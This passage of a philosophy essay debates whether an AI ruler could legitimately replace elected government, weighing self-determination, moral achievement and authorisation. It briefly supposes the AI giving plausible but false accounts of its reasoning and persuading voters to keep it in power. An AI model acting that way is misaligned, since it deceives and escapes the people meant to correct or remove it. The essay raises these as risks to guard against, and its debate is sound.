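Colonial rule is a poor test of the argument, though, because it was rarely benevolent and it ranked one people below another, which is already wrong on grounds of equality. Post-war Germany is a somewhat better test. Suppose the Western Allies had never allowed the elections of 1949, and had governed West Germany more wisely than its own politicians went on to do. Most people would think the Germans had a complaint, but part of it would be that foreigners were giving them orders. No foreign nation would be in charge under an algocrat,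 so we can't be sure how much of the complaint would remain.

Japan's constitution suggests that a people can adopt institutions somebody else designed, provided they are free to change them. American officials drafted it in about a week in February 1946, and the Japanese parliament debated it, made some changes and passed it. Some conservative politicians have called it a foreign imposition ever since, but many Japanese people came to regard it as theirs, and parliament did not amend a word of it in its first 75 years. The freedom to change laws is also the best answer to the objection that we all inherit nearly all our laws. A 20-year-old had no part in making her country's laws, but she can join other people in trying to change them, which she could not do under the algocrat.

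A more serious objection is that democracy already leaves many people alienated. Someone who has voted for the losing side all her life, or who belongs to a small minority whose concerns no party takes up, may not see the state as her work. Defenders of self-determination can reply that she can still argue, organise and hope to win. That is true, but self-determination then gives her much less than it gives the majority.

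This affects how much injustice the loss of self-determination could outweigh. Norwegians live at least four years longer than Americans on average, and some of the difference is due to policy. Hardly anyone concludes that Norway should govern the United States. We seem willing to accept quite large harms to keep self-government, although we may also think that Norwegians don't know America well and that Americans would resist.

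In a simplified, invented case, the algocrat would prevent 1,000 deaths a year that parliament's health policy allows in a country of 50 million people. If the risk is spread evenly, each citizen faces an extra 1 in 50,000 chance of dying each year. Americans' risk of dying on the roads is several times higher, and many people might reasonably accept the extra risk in order to govern themselves. But if all the deaths are among 100,000 very poor patients, each of them faces an extra 1% risk every year. They would have good reason to prefer the algocrat, since they would bear the added risk while the other 49.9 million people kept self-government without it.

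Self-determination is therefore a strong reason to keep a decent government whose faults affect everyone, but a weak reason to keep one that does severe injustice to a few. People can delegate some decisions without giving up self-determination. Citizens who let a central bank set interest rates can still see their institutions as their own, but they would need to set the general direction and be able to rebuild the institutions if they wished.

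### Collective moral achievement

Donahue argues that every form of epistocracy is fundamentally flawed because it doesn't give a people, as distinct from its individual members, enough opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He thinks this remains true however good technology becomes at identifying correct decisions.

If a machine moved your hand to return a lost wallet, the owner would have her money back, but you would deserve no credit. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, after campaigners collected well over a million signatures. Similarly, if an AI ruler had issued the same law, it would have done as much good, but abolition would not have been something the British people did. The argument requires that a people can have a moral record of its own, that it earns one only by using its own judgement, and that having one is valuable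 enough to justify some worse decisions.

The obvious objection is that those worse decisions harm people, and correcting an injustice can be an achievement only if somebody has suffered it first. British ships carried more than 1.5 million Africans into slavery between 1750 and 1807, when parliament banned the trade. An AI ruler in 1750 might have banned it at once. Nobody could decently have told the captives that the British people needed time to reach the right answer by themselves.

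Someone who accepts Donahue's view could reply that a people can achieve other things that don't require it to have done wrong, such as taking in refugees or paying to vaccinate children abroad. But if the algocrat would have vaccinated twice as many children, the ones who missed out are harmed for the sake of somebody else's moral record. The argument is most persuasive when the people who would suffer from the mistakes would also get the credit.

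Another difficulty is that people can achieve a great deal together outside government. The Royal National Lifeboat Institution, a charity that relies mainly on donations and volunteer crews, has saved more than 140,000 lives around Britain and Ireland since 1824. The algocrat would have no reason to abolish it. Anyone who thinks this isn't enough would have to argue that a charity's members are only part of a people, while a law commits everyone, including those who would never have volunteered.

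Suppose instead that, after ten years of trials and public debate, voters hand power to the algocrat because it would treat the poor more fairly than they have. Giving up power for other people's sake might be one of the finest things a country has ever done. The voters would deserve credit for that choice, just as a gambler deserves credit for asking his sister to take control of his wages and for not demanding the money back every Friday. But if she invests it brilliantly, the credit for that is hers.

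But sixty years after the vote, nearly everyone who chose the algocrat would be dead, and their grandchildren would be living under a good decision they didn't make. They might vote to keep a system that works well, but that would be a small achievement compared with the original choice. How serious this is depends on how much opportunity to make good political decisions is adequate, and one in a generation doesn't seem like much.

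Donahue's argument supports letting people keep the decisions where doing right is difficult or requires sacrifice, but not those such as how wide to make a cycle lane, which earn nobody moral credit. People could take the algocrat's advice on the difficult decisions without losing all the credit, since someone who knows that she ought to give a tenth of her income to the poor still has to give it. But if parliament passed the algocrat's recommendations without considering them, parliament would deserve little or no credit.

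### Authorisation

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) begins with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected parliaments with legislatures chosen by lot. Each legislature would have about 300 members serving three-year terms and would deal with a single subject, such as farming or taxes. Guerrero thinks these legislatures would be harder for rich interests to buy, would respond better to public opinion and would govern better.

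Slater replies that if these were the only things that mattered, we should prefer an AI. He imagines one called Landru, after a computer that runs a society in *Star Trek*. Landru tracks everyone's opinions through surveys and social media and designs policies that people would support if they were fully informed. Politicians begin to copy its proposals, and eventually voters decide in a referendum to let it make policy directly. Slater assumes that the policies are excellent and that people would have wanted them, but he thinks something is still missing, which he calls authorisation.

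Slater's example is an assistant who orders new furniture for her employer without asking. Even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture, he can reasonably feel wronged. If he had told her to make such decisions herself, she wouldn't have wronged him, but he might still feel that he had missed out on something. Slater explains this by the value of autonomy. He draws on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that an autonomous person decides what is valuable and lives by that decision in a way that makes her responsible for the shape of her life. Slater assumes that the same is true of a people.

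Slater concludes that authorisation has to be regular, because autonomy is a feature of a whole life rather than a single choice. It also has to be informed, because people can't be answerable for decisions they know nothing about. A legislature chosen by lot could satisfy both conditions by explaining its proposals and putting them to a vote. He mentions Ireland, where a citizens' assembly considered abortion before the country voted on it.

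Landru would also have to explain to people why it preferred a policy to the alternatives. Slater doesn't expect everybody to follow the explanation, as long as some people can understand it and explain it to the others. He thinks the public can't authorise Landru's decisions if nobody can understand how it reaches them, even if every one is correct.

Explanations would have to meet a fairly high standard to serve this purpose. If Landru proposed a higher fuel tax, the explanation would need to list the options Landru had rejected, identify who would lose money, and show how much weight Landru gave to drivers' costs compared with emissions. It would also have to give Landru's actual reasons. In *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, the philosopher John Tasioulas mentions an AI that could tell huskies from wolves, but did it by checking whether there was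 snow in the picture. A system like that could easily come with a plausible but false explanation about ears and muzzles.

Researchers could check the explanation by testing whether it helps people predict what Landru will do. They could show it to 200 citizens and ask whether Landru would still raise the tax if, for example, fuel prices doubled or most cars were electric. If the citizens were right about 90% of the time, they would have learned something from it about how Landru decides, whereas being right 50% of the time would be no better than tossing a coin.

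The hardest question for Slater is whether existing democracies meet his standard. Few voters could explain why their government chose one fuel tax over another. The Noema essay *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* says that representative government replaced direct civic agency with "periodic, symbolic acts of consent". Slater counts voting for representatives as a kind of authorisation, and allows that the public may sometimes only need to indicate a general direction. But if that is enough, citizens might authorise Landru in the same way. If it isn't, much of the law in every democracy also lacks authorisation.

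Viehoff raises another problem for arguments that base democratic authority on autonomy. Suppose a town of 10,000 voters decides whether shops may open on Sundays. A shopkeeper gains a tiny share of control over everyone else's Sundays and loses nearly all control over her own. If autonomy means running your own life, she ends up with far less of it. The best reply is that she could not have kept full control anyway, since the town needs some rule about Sundays. With a vote she has a ten-thousandth of the control over that rule, and with Landru she has none. That difference is small for any one person, so the argument depends heavily on Slater's assumption that the town's autonomy matters as well as hers.

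### Can an AI solve political problems?

These arguments grant that an AI could govern better, which some philosophers deny. The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity holds that AI can't take over politics however much it improves. His claim is about what AI can do, not what it ought to do. He argues that people and machines make decisions in very different ways, and that people are better suited to the part of politics that is truly political.

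Tasioulas argues that democracy collects citizens' considered judgements about the common good, not merely their preferences. Citizens form these judgements by arguing with each other as equals, and an AI that predicted the most popular option would miss this. He adds that AI systems are intelligent only about means, so they can't grasp which ends are worth pursuing.

The claim about AI's abilities may not last. People have often been wrong about what machines would never do, and it is unclear what evidence would show that a system had grasped a worthwhile end rather than just written about it convincingly. The claim also conflicts with Lechterman's description of the algocrat, which would judge ends as well as means.

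Another claim, which doesn't depend on technology, is that some political disputes may have no correct answer. Suppose a town has £1 million and can build either a swimming pool or a library. The residents are divided, and each side has good reasons. An AI could predict which would win a vote, and it could show that a third plan would waste the money. But if neither building is better, the residents are deciding what kind of town to live in. An AI that chose the library would be no more correct than one that chose the pool, so its superior judgement would give nobody a reason to let it choose.

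Sometimes people must also agree on what the problem is. Some see homelessness mainly as a shortage of houses, and others as a matter of addiction, low wages or public order. An AI that set out to reduce the number of people sleeping on the street would already have taken a side, since the police can reduce that number by moving people to the next town.

This doesn't apply to all of politics, because some laws, such as those that allowed slavery, are plainly unjust. The argument is therefore a good reason to leave choices between reasonable ends to the people who will live with them, but not a reason for them to reject the algocrat's advice about which options are unjust or won't work.

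### A vote to renew the AI

Voters might install the algocrat themselves, as Slater's citizens do with Landru. *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund 2019) discusses the old puzzle of whether a country must remain democratic even if its voters would decide against democracy. Rousseau objected that a people can't promise to want whatever a ruler will want tomorrow. His objection would apply to a single vote that bound everyone forever, but not to a vote that people repeat.

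Slater considers a vote every fifty years as an extreme example. Someone who lives to 80 has 62 years as an adult, so she would get one chance to vote on the algocrat, or at most two. With a vote every five years, she would get about twelve.

The equality argument would be satisfied if everyone's vote counted equally and nobody could adjust the system between votes. The self-determination argument is harder to satisfy. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly set out ways a colony could become self-governing without full independence. It could freely choose to associate with another country, but its people had to remain free to change that status and to decide their own internal constitution. A renewal vote would let people change their status, but the algocrat would make the internal decisions. People who choose to stay under another country's sovereignty usually keep many internal decisions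 for themselves. Falkland Islanders voted by 1,513 to 3 in 2013 to remain a British territory, and their elected assembly runs most of their domestic affairs.

A yes-or-no vote would also give the algocrat very little information about what people want. Suppose 40% of voters want it to give more weight to jobs, 35% want it to give more weight to the climate, and 25% want parliament back. It wins renewal with 75% of the vote, but neither group of supporters has influenced its direction. In an ordinary election they could have voted for different parties. A ballot with several versions of the algocrat, each with published weights, would let voters choose its goals, and with honest explanations it might satisfy Slater. The vote would then resemble an election in which every party had the same excellent civil service, though voters could still not send anyone to argue for a compromise after the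 count.

Voters must also feel able to say no. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy requires people to authorise their rulers conditionally, within a community of relative equals. If people regard an AI as superintelligent, their authorisation becomes unconditional, because nobody seems qualified to resist its judgement.

This is a serious worry, but it doesn't apply to every reason for voting no. A voter who thinks the algocrat's health policy is wrong may well feel unqualified to say so, but she needs no expertise to prefer that her country make its own decisions, including some worse ones. However, her neighbours may think her selfish if everyone knows that a return to parliament would lead to 1,000 more deaths a year. The algocrat could also persuade people to keep it in power, so it would have to stay out of the campaign,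 and some other body would have to run the vote and publish the case against renewal.

An instrumentalist might leave some policy areas or one region under elected government to keep the transfer of power reversible. This would also make the algocrat's rule easier to refuse, because voters could compare it with elected government.
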